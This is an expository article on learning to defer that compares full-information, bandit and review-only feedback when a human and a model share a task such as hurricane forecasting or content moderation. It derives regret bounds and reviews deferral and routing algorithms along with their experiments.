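# Full-information and bandit feedback when a human and a model share a task: can the model be monitored without using it?

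## What can be seen of a human and a model that share a task?

A human and a machine-learning model can often do the same job. A weather service can publish the hurricane track that a forecaster draws or the one that a model computes, and a website can let a moderator or a classifier decide whether a post stays up. An organisation that wants to pass such work from the human to the model needs to know how well the model does. Whether it can find out depends on the feedback it gets, and the theory of repeated decisions distinguishes two main kinds. Under full-information feedback, the organisation learns how well the model did on every case, including the cases that the human handled. Under bandit feedback, it learns only how well whichever of the two handled the case did. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name to a gambler in front of several slot machines,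 or one-armed bandits, which look identical but pay differently. The gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays.

The difference between full-information and bandit feedback matters to anyone who wants to switch safely from a human to a model. Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* that with full information, an organisation can keep paying for human-level work while it monitors the model, then switch once the model could do better. With bandit feedback, they write, the organisation has to choose the model to learn how it performs, which means trying a model of unknown quality on real cases. Scoring a model on cases where nobody uses its output is called passive monitoring. Whether this works in practice depends on details that the terms "full-information" and "bandit" don't cover.

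### How the sharing works

The operator is whoever runs the task. Cases arrive one after another, numbered 1 to $T$, and each is one instance of the task, such as a storm to forecast or a post to judge. A rule assigns each case to either the human or the model. Assigning a case to the human is called deferral, and research on finding good rules of this kind is called learning to defer.

The answer that the operator uses earns a reward from 0 to 1. For case $t$, the human's answer would earn $r_{h,t}$ and the model's would earn $r_{m,t}$. Both rewards are defined for every case, but the operator collects only the one for the answer used. The other is counterfactual, meaning the reward that the operator would have collected by using the other answer.

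In the version that Reid and colleagues study, the rule can use the visible features of each case, and human work has a price. Deferring case $t$ costs some amount $c_t$ between 0 and 1, the model costs nothing, and the total spent on the human must stay within a fixed budget $B$. So the rule has to settle whether the human would do better on this case and also whether the improvement is worth the money. (They go on to build a learning algorithm for the problem and to test it on records of human performance.)

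Regret is the total reward lost compared with a stated alternative. If $a_t$ stands for whoever actually served case $t$, then

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{\text{alternative},\,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{a_t,\,t}.$$

Regret can be interpreted only once the alternative it is measured against is named. Reid and colleagues use the best fixed rule that stays within the budget on average, which only someone who already knew how well the human and the model perform could write down. An operator considering replacement will usually care about simpler alternatives, such as giving every case to the human or to whichever of the two is better overall. The human's performance is the baseline that the replacement must not fall below, so positive regret against the human alone means that the cases would have gone better overall if the human had handled all of them.

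For simplicity, most of this literature assumes that the human does not learn. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2020) points out that learning to defer treats the human as a fixed decision maker in this way. A setting is stationary if the mix of cases, the human's skill and the model's skill all stay the same.

Six invented cases will make the definitions concrete. Each answer is right (1) or wrong (0), and the rule simply alternates between the two.

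| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who serves | human | model | human | model | human | model | |
| Human's reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model's reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Reward collected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The human alone would have earned 4, so regret against the baseline is 4 − 4 = 0. The model alone would have earned 5, so regret against the better of the two is 1. A rule with perfect foresight would have earned 6, because at least one of them was right in every case. Six cases are far too few to establish anything about skill, but they show which parts of this table an operator could fill in.

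### "Full information" has two meanings

Reid and colleagues define feedback by whose reward the operator observes on each case. Under bandit feedback, the operator observes only the reward of whoever served. Under full information, it observes the model's reward as well, even when the human served. Content moderation is one of their examples of bandit feedback, since a decision not taken may leave nothing to observe. Investment is their example of both. An investment decision can make it impossible to tell how the alternative would have done, but an operator can also price a portfolio it never bought afterwards from market data, so long as buying it would not have moved the market much. The same business can therefore have either kind of feedback, depending on the size of its trades.

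Reid and colleagues use "full information" for a setting in which the operator sees both rewards when the human serves but only the model's reward when the model serves, so nobody learns what the human would have achieved in the second case. The term has a stronger sense in the older literature on prediction with expert advice, which studies repeated choices among several advisers. There, as Arora, Marinov and Mohri (2019) explain in *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs*, the learner finds out the loss of every action on every round (a loss is a reward with its sign reversed). Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, apply that stronger sense to deferral and describe the weaker pattern separately: if outcomes always appear but an expert's answer appears only when someone requests it, the operator can score its own prediction every time but usually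 cannot score the experts it did not ask. Slivkins calls anything between full and bandit feedback "partial feedback". From here on, "full information" has Reid and colleagues' meaning, and "two-sided" refers to the stronger sense.

The imbalance arises because running a model on one more case usually costs almost nothing, while a person's time is expensive. If nobody asks the person about a case, there is no human answer to score.

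In a fourth pattern, review-only feedback, the operator learns about the model only when it does not use the model's answer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model whose answers go either straight to the user or to an expert for review. If the operator defers, it learns whether the model's answer was right once the expert has worked through the queue, but if it accepts the answer, it never learns this. The paper contrasts this setting with the bandit feedback of Reid and colleagues, where the operator sees the reward of an automated answer and learns about the model only by using it.

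Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, use a notation that covers all of these. Draw a dot for each possible choice, and an arrow from one dot to another if making the first choice reveals how the other would have done. An arrow from a dot to itself means that the choice reveals its own result. With one dot for the human and one for the model:

- Bandit feedback is the two self-arrows and nothing else.
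- Full information adds an arrow from human to model.
- Two-sided full information also adds the arrow from model to human.
- Review-only feedback has arrows leaving the human dot and none leaving the model dot.

The last of these drawings shows an old problem called apple tasting. An inspector can taste an apple and throw it away, learning whether it was rotten, or ship it untasted and learn nothing. The inspector bears the loss for every rotten apple shipped, but doesn't know how many there were.

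| Pattern | What the operator sees when the human serves | What the operator sees when the model serves | A real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided full information | both rewards | both rewards | forecasting a hurricane's track |
| Full information | both rewards | the model's reward | choosing a fund's stocks |
| Bandit | the human's reward | the model's reward | choosing which article a news site shows a visitor |
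| Review-only | whether the model was right, going by the human's answer | nothing | deciding whether a post is harmful |

### The six cases under each pattern

Each pattern leaves different gaps in the table of six cases. A dash marks a reward that the operator does not see.

| Pattern | Human's rewards, cases 1 to 6 | Model's rewards, cases 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided full information | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
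| Full information | 1, –, 0, –, 1, – | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Bandit | 1, –, 0, –, 1, – | –, 0, –, 1, –, 1 |
| Review-only | presumed right | 1, –, 0 (in truth 1), –, 1, – |

With two-sided feedback, the operator can compute both regrets exactly. Hurricane forecasting comes close. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center issue an official forecast every six hours, and at the end of the season the center measures how far each forecast position was from where the storm went. It does the same for computer models, which since 2025 have included one from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the 2025 Atlantic season. Two days ahead, over 135 forecasts, the official track was off by an average of 49.2 nautical miles and DeepMind's by 41.4. Five days ahead, over 59 forecasts, the official track was slightly closer,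 at 168.5 nautical miles against 173.1. In 2026, the model's track errors were below the official ones through September 6, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

The centre compares models only over an identical set of forecasts. In 2025, the official error averaged 53.4 nautical miles across all 148 of the centre's two-day Atlantic forecasts. DeepMind's model averaged 41.4, but it was not available for the first two storms. Comparing these two averages would put the model's lead at 12.0 miles instead of 7.8, because the official average includes two storms that the model's does not.

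Hurricane forecasting falls short of the ideal in one respect, because the human column records forecasts made by people who could consult the new models. According to a National Weather Service question-and-answer page, the centre began to use AI systems as guidance during the 2025 season.

If the operator cannot see the human's results on the cases that the model serves, it still has full information about the model. It knows that the model would have earned 5 and that regret against the model alone is 1. But it no longer knows what the human would have earned alone. It saw the human earn 2 on cases 1, 3 and 5, and the three unseen cases could have added anything from 0 to 3, so the human's total lies between 2 and 5. Regret against the human therefore lies between −2 and 1, and the operator cannot tell whether sharing the task did any harm compared with leaving it to the human.

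Stock picking is a task of this kind. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes a study by deHaan and colleagues in which a model trained on market data from 1980 to 1990 revised the holdings of about 3,300 actively managed American funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020. Without buying any shares, the researchers calculated what each revised portfolio would have returned, then reset it to the manager's real holdings for the next quarter. The managers had beaten their benchmarks by 2.8 million dollars a quarter, and the revisions would have added another 17.1 million. If the model had run the funds, scoring the managers would have been much harder, because there would have been no manager's portfolio to price unless someone had kept paying the managers to draw one up.

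Under bandit feedback, the operator sees only six of the twelve rewards. The human gets 2 out of 3 and the model gets 2 out of 3, so the operator records a tie, although the model was better by 5 to 4 over all six cases. The two regrets were 0 and 1 under full information, but the operator now knows only that each lies between −2 and 1. The operator also can't make the like-for-like comparison that the hurricane centre insists on, because each case appears in only one of the two records. In Slivkins's example, a news site picks an article for each visitor and sees whether the visitor clicks. If an editor and a model share the picking, the site learns whether each visitor clicked on the article shown, but not whether they would have clicked on the other one.

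The review-only operator is the worst informed of the four, and on these six cases it ranks the human and the model in the wrong order. It takes the human's answer as the truth. On case 3 the human was wrong and the model was right, so the operator marks the model's correct answer as a mistake. It therefore scores the model 2 out of 3 and presumes the human perfect. The model's one real mistake, on case 2, went out without review, and nobody noticed it. The operator also does not know the total reward it collected.

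Both papers that model this pattern avoid the problem on case 3 by assuming that the human is right. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the correct answer, and *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) assumes that a reviewer observes a post's true harm. These assumptions are convenient for studying when to ask for a review, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether to replace the reviewer, because they leave no way for the model to outperform the reviewer.

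Content moderation also shows how little an operator may see in practice. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or some four million posts per reviewer. They describe a common arrangement in which a model estimates how harmful a post is likely to be. The operator removes posts that score above an upper threshold, keeps those below a lower one, and sends only the posts in between to a human. The operator therefore learns mainly whether borderline posts are harmful. It learns nothing about the posts on which the model was confident, including those the model got wrong.

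Reid and colleagues class moderation as a bandit problem, while Lykouris and Weng treat it as a review-only one. The two classifications fit different rewards. If the reward is whether the decision matches a sound judgement of the post, a reviewer can determine it whether the post was left up or taken down. If the reward is the effect the post would have had on its readers, nobody can observe that effect once the post is taken down. The feedback pattern therefore depends on both the task and the chosen reward, so an operator who redefines success may change what it can observe.

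### What it takes to score a model that nobody is using

For every case, passive monitoring needs the model's output, the outcome that output would have had, and a way to score it.

The model's output is easy to see, but it has to be the output that the operator would have had in time. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that the noon run of the main American weather model finishes about an hour after forecasters have published the noon forecast. To judge the model fairly, the hurricane centre scores the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

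Running the model in parallel with the human supplies only the model's output. A news site, for example, can easily have a model pick an article for every visitor while the page shows the editor's choice. Visitors can't click on the model's picks, except where the model and the editor picked the same article, in which case one click counts for both. Reid and colleagues write that in the bandit setting the model "cannot be run in parallel with the human". This is seldom literally true, but the second half of their sentence makes the important point that the operator has to choose the model to obtain a performance.

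An operator can score an answer it didn't use if the outcome doesn't depend on which answer it used. Montreuil and colleagues state a related condition, non-intervention, under which requesting an expert's answer does not change what happens, just as "a forecast does not affect the weather". Passive monitoring requires the stronger condition that *acting* on the answer would not have changed what happens either. A storm's path meets this condition, but the number of people who leave the coast in time depends on which forecast they heard, so an operator that scored forecasts by lives saved would get only bandit feedback. The stock-picking study is an intermediate case because it uses real prices but assumes that the model's trades would not have changed them. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, told Walsh that much of the advantage would go away if every investor used the tool.

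Scoring can be the obstacle even when the outcome is known. Whether a model answered a medical question correctly does not depend on anyone acting on the answer, but someone competent has to mark it. Hurricane forecasts also need this work, because the centre measures each one against a track that analysts reconstruct after the storm and deliberately smooth.

A missing score and a missing outcome need different remedies. The review-only operator lacks scores, but it can pay reviewers to check a sample of the answers that the model has already sent out. The news site lacks clicks on articles that it never showed. Reviewers cannot supply those clicks, so the site can observe them only by showing the articles that the model chooses.

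## Which feedback shows soonest who does the task better?

The news site loses clicks if it tries an unproven model that is worse than the editor, or keeps the editor when the model is better. The lost clicks are its regret against the better of the two, and their number depends on the feedback pattern.

The calculation is simplest in a stationary setting with no features and no budget. Suppose either the human or the model earns $D$ more per case on average. The expected regret is then $D$ times the number of cases that the worse one serves. For example, if one is right on 95% of cases and the other on 90%, then $D = 0.05$. An operator who doesn't know which is better and leaves all of a million cases to the worse one would get 50,000 fewer correct answers.

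### When the operator sees both every time

Under two-sided full information, the operator can follow the leader, meaning that it gives each case to whichever of the two has the higher total so far. The worse one then serves a case only if luck has put it level or ahead. After $n$ cases, the difference between the two totals is a sum of $n$ independent terms, each between −1 and 1, with average $D$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such a sum is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

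$$P(\text{worse one level or ahead after } n \text{ cases}) \le e^{-nD^2/2}.$$

Adding up these probabilities from $n = 0$ onwards shows that the worse one serves at most $1 + 2/D^2$ cases on average. Multiplying by $D$ gives

$$\text{expected regret} \le D + \frac{2}{D}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of cases $T$, so in the example the operator loses at most about 40 correct answers, whether it handles ten thousand cases or a billion. The real loss is smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for noisier rewards than these. If the human and the model make their mistakes independently, a normal approximation gives a loss of about 28 cases, or 1.4 correct answers.

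*Bandits with Side Observations* (Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet, 2018) also shows that, with full information, the regret of following the leader stays bounded however long the task goes on. *From Many Models, One* (2025), on combining economic forecasts, gives a bound of order $(\log K)/D$ for $K$ forecasters. The operator never has to experiment, because it learns the same thing whichever option it uses.

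### When the operator sees only whoever served

Following the leader can fail badly under bandit feedback. Suppose the model is better than the human, and the operator starts by trying each once. With probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, the model gets its case wrong and the human gets theirs right. The model's average is then 0 and the human's can never fall to 0, so the operator never uses the model again. Over a million cases, this possibility alone raises the expected regret by about 2,250 correct answers, and the figure grows in proportion to $T$.

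The operator therefore has to keep giving some cases to the one that looks worse. Lai and Robbins showed how many, in a result that Caron, Kveton and colleagues (2012) recall in *Leveraging Side Observations in Stochastic Bandits*: the regret must grow at least as fast as $\log T$. *Bandit Problems with Side Observations* states the version for two options. For large $T$, the worse one has to serve at least about

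$$\frac{\log T}{K}$$

cases, where $K$ measures how quickly observations distinguish the worse one's success rate from the better one's. The result applies to any rule that does well whichever of the two is better. (A rule that always picks the model has no regret if the model happens to be better, but it isn't learning anything.)

The logarithm arises because the operator has to rule out bad luck. Suppose the one that looks worse has handled $n$ cases. It might be the better one and have had an unlucky run, but the probability of such a run shrinks like $e^{-nK}$. An operator who mistakenly stopped trying it would lose something on nearly all the remaining cases, so the expected loss from this error is proportional to $T e^{-nK}$. To keep that small as $T$ grows, $n$ has to grow like $(\log T)/K$. When the gap is small, $K$ is roughly proportional to $D^2$, so the regret grows like $(\log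 T)/D$.

For success rates of 90% and 95%, $K$ is about 0.0207. The worse of the two then has to handle about 446 of ten thousand cases, which loses about 22 correct answers, or 669 of a million, which loses about 33. These losses are small for a large operator, but they are many times the 1.4 lost under two-sided full information, and they keep growing as the number of cases rises.

Simple rules cost more than this minimum. An operator might hold a trial in which the human and the model serve equally many cases, then give everything to the winner. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, bounds the regret of such a trial of the best length by

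$$\frac{4}{D}\left(\log\frac{TD^2}{4} + 1\right),$$

which is never more than about $2.5\sqrt{T}$. For the example with a million cases, the bound is about 595 correct answers. Most of that comes from the trial itself, in which each of the two serves about 10,300 cases. Choosing this length requires knowing $D$ in advance, and an operator who knew the gap would already know a good deal about the model.

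Rules based on upper confidence bounds need no such knowledge. They estimate each option's reward optimistically by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average, and the operator always picks the option with the higher total. In the version that Caron and colleagues describe, the bonus after $t$ cases for an option seen $N$ times is $\sqrt{2\log t / N}$. If an option goes unseen, its bonus slowly grows until the operator tries it again. This achieves logarithmic regret, and Reid and colleagues' algorithm uses the same principle.

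### When the human's cases also show how the model did

Full information in Reid and colleagues' sense lies between these two settings, because the operator always sees the model but sees the human only on deferred cases. How much of a disadvantage this is depends on whether the human or the model does the task better.

One rule is to defer to the human by default and use the model on case $t$ only if its average lead on the $N$ cases deferred so far exceeds $\sqrt{6\log t / N}$. The operator can compute this lead because both rewards are visible on deferred cases. If the human is actually better, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most $1/t^2$ that the lead is that large. These probabilities add up to less than 1 over any number of cases, so the rule wrongly gives the model fewer than one case on average.

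If the model is better, the same rule keeps deferring until $N$ is of order $(\log T)/D^2$, and so loses on the order of $(\log T)/D$ correct answers. In the example with a million cases, this crude margin means deferring roughly 33,000 times and losing about 1,660 correct answers. A sharper test would need closer to the 669 deferrals in Lai and Robbins's result, but for any rule that does well whether the human or the model is better, the number of deferrals must grow with $\log T$. While the model is answering, the operator doesn't see how the human would have done, and so has to defer now and then to check that the human's earlier results weren't just bad luck.

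The literature on side observations supports this asymmetry. Caron and colleagues prove that regret must grow logarithmically unless choosing a best option also reveals all the others. Their theorem covers links that work in both directions, whereas here the link runs only from the human to the model. Atsidakou, Papadigenopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically-Optimal Gaussian Bandits with Side Observations*, allow one-way links for rewards with normally distributed noise. They find the coefficient of $\log T$ by working out the smallest total loss from choices that provide enough observations of every option. If the human is better, deferring loses nothing and also shows the model's reward, so the coefficient is zero. If the model is better, the human can be observed only by deferring, and each deferral loses $D$.

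Review-only feedback gives the same two rates, provided someone also scores the human's answers instead of assuming they are correct. The default rule above works unchanged because it uses only what the operator sees on deferred cases. When the model is better, the logarithmic regret has a larger constant because the operator has to use deferrals to learn about the model as well as the human.

| Pattern | Regret if the human is better | Regret if the model is better |
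|---|---|---|
| Two-sided full information | at most about $1/D$ | at most about $1/D$ |
| Full information | at most about $1/D$ | about $(\log T)/D$ |
| Bandit | about $(\log T)/D$ | about $(\log T)/D$ |
| Review-only | at most about $1/D$ | about $(\log T)/D$ |

An operator can stop the regret from growing with $\log T$ by making a few extra observations. Degenne and colleagues study bandit feedback in which, on a small share $\varepsilon$ of cases, the operator also observes an option that it did not use. They prove that the regret then stays bounded for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, at about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/D$ up to constant factors and smaller terms. If the model serves a million cases and a human also answers one in a hundred of them, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is 4.6, compared with 13.8 for $\log T$. For $D = 0.05$, the regret would stop growing after roughly 20,000 cases. The extra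 observations don't reduce the reward, but somebody still has to pay the human.

### Worst-case rates

All these formulas depend on the gap $D$, which the operator doesn't know. A worst-case rate instead gives the largest regret over all possible gaps. Regret is small when the gap is tiny, because choosing the worse performer loses little per case, and when the gap is large, because the operator soon detects it. Regret is largest when the operator can only just detect the gap in $T$ cases, which happens when the gap is about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Using the worse performer throughout then loses about $T \times 1/\sqrt{T} = \sqrt{T}$ correct answers, or 1,000 in a million cases.

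Alon and colleagues derived these rates for every drawing of dots and arrows, without assuming a stationary setting. They call an option strongly observable if choosing it reveals its reward, or if choosing each of the other options does. If all options are strongly observable, the worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. If every option's reward is revealed by some choice but at least one option is not strongly observable, the regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. If no choice reveals some option's reward, the regret is proportional to $T$, and the operator cannot learn.

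All four feedback patterns for a human and a model fall into the $\sqrt{T}$ class. Review-only feedback belongs there because deferring to the human, the only option besides the model, reveals how the model did. *Learning on the Edge* (2022) points out that a feedback graph with two options is either strongly observable or impossible to learn from, so the intermediate rate requires at least three options.

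An outside examination could supply the third option. Suppose nobody can score the routine work of either the human or the model, but a slow examination of a case shows how well both would have done. Because of the delay, an examined case turns out worse than any other, so examining is never the best choice. If the operator examines $N$ cases, it loses about $N$. It can still misjudge the gap between the human and the model by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which adds a loss of up to $T/\sqrt{N}$ over the rest of the $T$ cases. The total loss is smallest when $N$ is about $T^{2/3}$. For a million cases, it is then around 10,000 instead of 1,000.

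Worst-case rates show little of the difference between full-information and bandit feedback. Degenne and colleagues note that, without assuming stationarity, the regret with $K$ options is of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$ under two-sided full information and $\sqrt{KT}$ under bandit feedback, so both grow with the same power of $T$. In a stationary setting, the full-information regret is bounded, while the bandit regret grows without limit. *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) also states that worst-case rates can be too pessimistic when the losses come from a favourable random source.

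### How Reid and colleagues' algorithm shares the cases

Reid and colleagues again include the features and the budget $B$. They write the $d$ features of each case as a vector $x_t$ and assume a generalised linear model, in which each expected reward is a weighted sum of the features passed through a fixed function $\mu$. For right-or-wrong answers, $\mu$ can be the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The human and the model have separate unknown weights, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_m$, and the cost of deferring has its own weights, $w$.

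The algorithm adapts earlier work by Agrawal and Devanur on bandits with budgets. It works as follows:

1. For an initial stretch of cases, it chooses between the human and the model at random, to gather data on both.
2. Before each later case, it estimates the weights for the human, the model and the cost from the rewards and costs observed so far. Under full information, the estimate for the model draws on every past case. Under bandit feedback, it draws only on the cases that the model served.
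3. It replaces each reward estimate with an optimistic one. The bonus is large if the operator has seen that option's reward on few similar cases, and small if it has seen it on many, whoever served them. For the cost, it uses an optimistically low estimate.
4. It defers if the human's optimistic reward exceeds the model's by more than the estimated cost multiplied by a price, $(T/B)\gamma_t$.
5. It then adjusts $\gamma_t$. If the case cost more than the average allowance of $B/T$, the price of human time rises. If the case cost less, or the model served it for nothing, the price falls.

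The algorithm defers to the human only while its total spending is below $B - 1$. After that, the model handles every case. The price is meant to delay this by reserving the human for cases where the gain justifies the expense.

Provided that $B > \sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$, Reid and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

$$d\sqrt{T}\left(1 + \frac{\text{OPT}}{B}\right),$$

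leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the noise in the rewards and on how steep $\mu$ can be. OPT is the total expected reward of their benchmark, the best fixed rule that stays within the budget on average. If the budget is a fixed share of $T$, the regret therefore grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

The bound is the same under full-information and bandit feedback, probably because full information reduces only the errors about the model, and regret also comes from errors about the human. The algorithm can learn the human's weights only by deferring under either kind of feedback, and the regret from this learning alone can be of order $\sqrt{T}$. Features also make the $1/D$ rates harder to reach, because the human may be better on some cases and the model on others, and the gap is close to zero near the boundary between those cases.

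Read literally, the budget condition requires a large budget, about 15,000 for $d = 20$ and $T = 50{,}000$. Reid and colleagues stress that the condition concerns orders of magnitude and hides constant factors, and their first experiment uses a budget of 8,000.

### What the experiments found

In that experiment, Reid and colleagues generated 50,000 artificial cases with 20 yes-or-no features, drew the weights at random, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The regret grew more slowly than the number of cases, as the theory predicts. They then varied the budget and compared the algorithm with simple alternatives, such as always using the model or spending the budget on arbitrary cases. The algorithm clearly beat these and came close to the best fixed rule. When the human was good exactly where the model was bad, however, it did not do significantly better than a rule that was given the model's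 expected reward and deferred to the human whenever this was low, since finding the model's weak cases also found the human's strong ones.

Two further tests used records of human performance. In the knapsack problem, a person chooses items to get the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The records came from 396 participants, who each solved ten 18-item problems and reached 89.5% of the best possible value on average. The "model" was a short program that repeatedly adds the item with the most value per unit of weight and stops at four items. Reid and colleagues chose it because it performs about as well as people on average but does well on different problems. The penalty for deferring to the participant was the time they took.

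With an unlimited budget, the algorithm clearly beat both the participants and the program. A variant that used small neural networks to find better features did better over time than the linear version. Regret seemed to grow like $t^{2/3}$ instead of the predicted $\sqrt{t}$. Reid and colleagues suggest that the theory's assumption about noise fails here, since harder problems may produce more erratic results. Cutting the budget raised regret substantially, because fewer deferrals left less data about the human.

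The other records, ImageNet-16H, contain 28,997 attempts by 145 people to classify distorted photographs into 16 categories. Reid and colleagues paired these attempts with two versions of an image classifier, one trained on distorted images. The algorithm did worst with the weaker classifier and the smallest budget. The human was often better than the classifier in that setting, so the algorithm needed to defer as many times as possible, but some people took far longer than others and it could not predict how long they would take.

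All of these experiments used full information. An appendix repeats the first artificial experiment and the knapsack task with bandit feedback, and reports no significant difference overall between the two kinds of feedback. Full information was slightly better on average on the artificial data, but the linear version did slightly better with bandit feedback on the knapsack task.

### Why the extra information helped so little

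Reid and colleagues briefly suggest that the knapsack result may have arisen because full information led the algorithm to explore the human too much. The rest of the explanation below is inferred from the algorithm's design, and they did not test it.

Under both kinds of feedback, the algorithm starts by choosing at random and then picks whichever option looks better after an optimistic adjustment, so it uses an unproven model on live cases from the beginning. This differs from the passive monitoring that Reid and colleagues describe when they set out the problem, in which the human stays in place until the model has proved itself. An operator who already uses the model often gains little from also observing it on the remaining cases.

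The budget has a similar effect. In the artificial data, deferring costs an average of about 1 per case, so a budget of 8,000 covers roughly one case in six, or somewhat more if the algorithm picks cases with low deferral costs. The model has to serve most of the 50,000 cases under either type of feedback, so bandit feedback hides its reward on only a minority of them. On the knapsack task with an unlimited budget, the human and the model have similar average skill. If each serves about half the cases, full information at most doubles the data on the model.

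A calculation without features shows how the extra data could do harm. Suppose 1,000 cases have passed and the human and the model have each handled 500. Under bandit feedback, the bonus $\sqrt{2\log t/N}$ is 0.166 for both, so it cancels out. Under full information, the operator has observed the model on all 1,000 cases, so the model's bonus falls to 0.118 while the human's stays at 0.166. The difference of 0.049 in the human's favor nearly cancels a real advantage of 0.05 for the model. The algorithm will therefore defer more often than it should, as Reid and colleagues suspected.

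Caron and colleagues had already found a better way to use side observations. Their simpler rule picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound and records whatever else that choice reveals, much as Reid and colleagues' algorithm does. Their improved rule uses the bounds only to decide which option most needs observing, then picks the option with the best average so far among those that would reveal it. Under full information, an operator following the improved rule who is unsure about the model would still defer to the human if the human has the better record, because deferring also reveals the model's reward. In tests on movie recommendation in dense social networks, the two rules learned between 2.2 and 14 times faster than a standard bandit rule.

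The appendix is therefore weak evidence about how much full information helps. It compares the two kinds of feedback using an algorithm that loses much of full information's advantage, on tasks where the model handles many cases anyway.

### Choosing among several models and experts

The difference is much larger in work on choosing among language models. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who sends each of $T$ prompts to one of $K$ models and can have only $m$ of the prompts evaluated. An evaluation reveals how well all $K$ models would have done on the prompt in the full-information version, but only how well the chosen model did in the bandit version. The bounds are of order $dT/\sqrt{m}$ and $dT\sqrt{K/m}$ respectively, so the bandit bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$.

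Both of Wei and colleagues' algorithms request an evaluation of whichever earlier prompt would reduce uncertainty most. The full-information algorithm, LimFullFeed, then uses the model with the best estimate for each new prompt. The bandit algorithm, LimBanFeed, has to add a bonus for uncertainty. The tests used 60,000 prompts and six language models from 2023, including versions of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2.

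| Evaluations | Regret of LimFullFeed | Regret of LimBanFeed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 672.9 | 3,583.4 | 5.3 |
| 5,000 | 214.1 | 2,295.7 | 10.7 |
| 20,000 | 73.6 | 1,567.9 | 21.3 |

The bounds suggest a ratio of about $\sqrt{6}$, or 2.4. Each full evaluation yields six rewards instead of one, but this explains only part of the difference. With 1,000 evaluations, LimFullFeed receives 6,000 rewards and has a regret of 673. With 10,000 evaluations, LimBanFeed receives 10,000 rewards and still has a regret of 1,839. The remaining difference probably arises because LimBanFeed has to explore by sending prompts to models that appear worse from earlier rewards.

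These results concern two-sided feedback, which is realistic for language models because an operator can cheaply run all six models on the same prompt. This would not hold if one of the six were a human. Other routing methods use feedback between full-information and bandit feedback. For example, *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) combines a learner that uses bandit feedback with one that uses a feedback graph.

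*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) again includes outside experts, who may come and go and whose skill may change. Under bandit feedback, the algorithm chooses at random on case $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half, which gives about 3,200 random choices over 100,000 cases. Under full information, it makes none. Dang and colleagues prove that the regret grows at most like $T^{2/3}$, improving to $\sqrt{T}$ if one choice is almost certainly right on every case. They accept the slower rate in return for a fast algorithm, whereas the slower rate in Alon and colleagues' classification has a different cause. Methods with a $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee exist for a limited set of rules, but they take too much computation when the set is large.

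A test of the algorithm used 100,000 news stories in four categories and three simulated experts, who each knew two of the categories. The experts' knowledge and availability changed during the run. The algorithm mostly consulted experts who could classify the story at hand, and its average loss stayed stable. It chose at random at a higher rate than in the theorem, about 6,100 times over the run. The test had no full-information version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better the algorithm would have done without those random choices.

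Dang and colleagues' algorithm also uses the fact that bandit feedback loses no information when only two answers are possible and no expert is available, because learning that the chosen answer was wrong reveals the right one. The same reasoning applies when a human and a model answer yes-or-no questions. If the operator records the model's unused answer and later learns whether the human's answer was right, the operator can score both and so has full information.

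## Can a model replace a human without a spell of worse service?

An operator who replaces a human with a model usually wants the total shortfall against the human to stay below a fixed number, however many cases arrive. This aim is narrower than low regret against the better of the two. Never using the model would achieve it, so the operator also wants to limit regret against the model in case the model is better. Whether both are possible depends on the feedback.

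### When both rewards are always visible

With two-sided full information, an algorithm can keep its regret against one alternative chosen in advance constant, while its regret against the best option is only slightly above the usual $\sqrt{T}$. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) found algorithms that do this in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*. Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, adapted one of them, a variant of an older algorithm called Prod, to a choice between an existing strategy and a new one. The human can be the existing strategy and the model the new one.

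The operator keeps a weight for each of them. The human's weight is $1-\eta$ and never changes. The model's weight starts at a small number $\eta$. On each case, the operator does two things:

1. It gives the case to the model with probability $p_t$, the model's share of the total weight.
2. It observes both rewards and multiplies the model's weight by $1 + \eta(r_{m,t} - r_{h,t})$.

For a million cases, a suitable $\eta$ is about 0.0019, so the model serves about one case in 540 at first. Its weight then compounds. If the model is right on 95% of cases and the human on 90%, the model's share reaches one half after roughly 68,000 cases.

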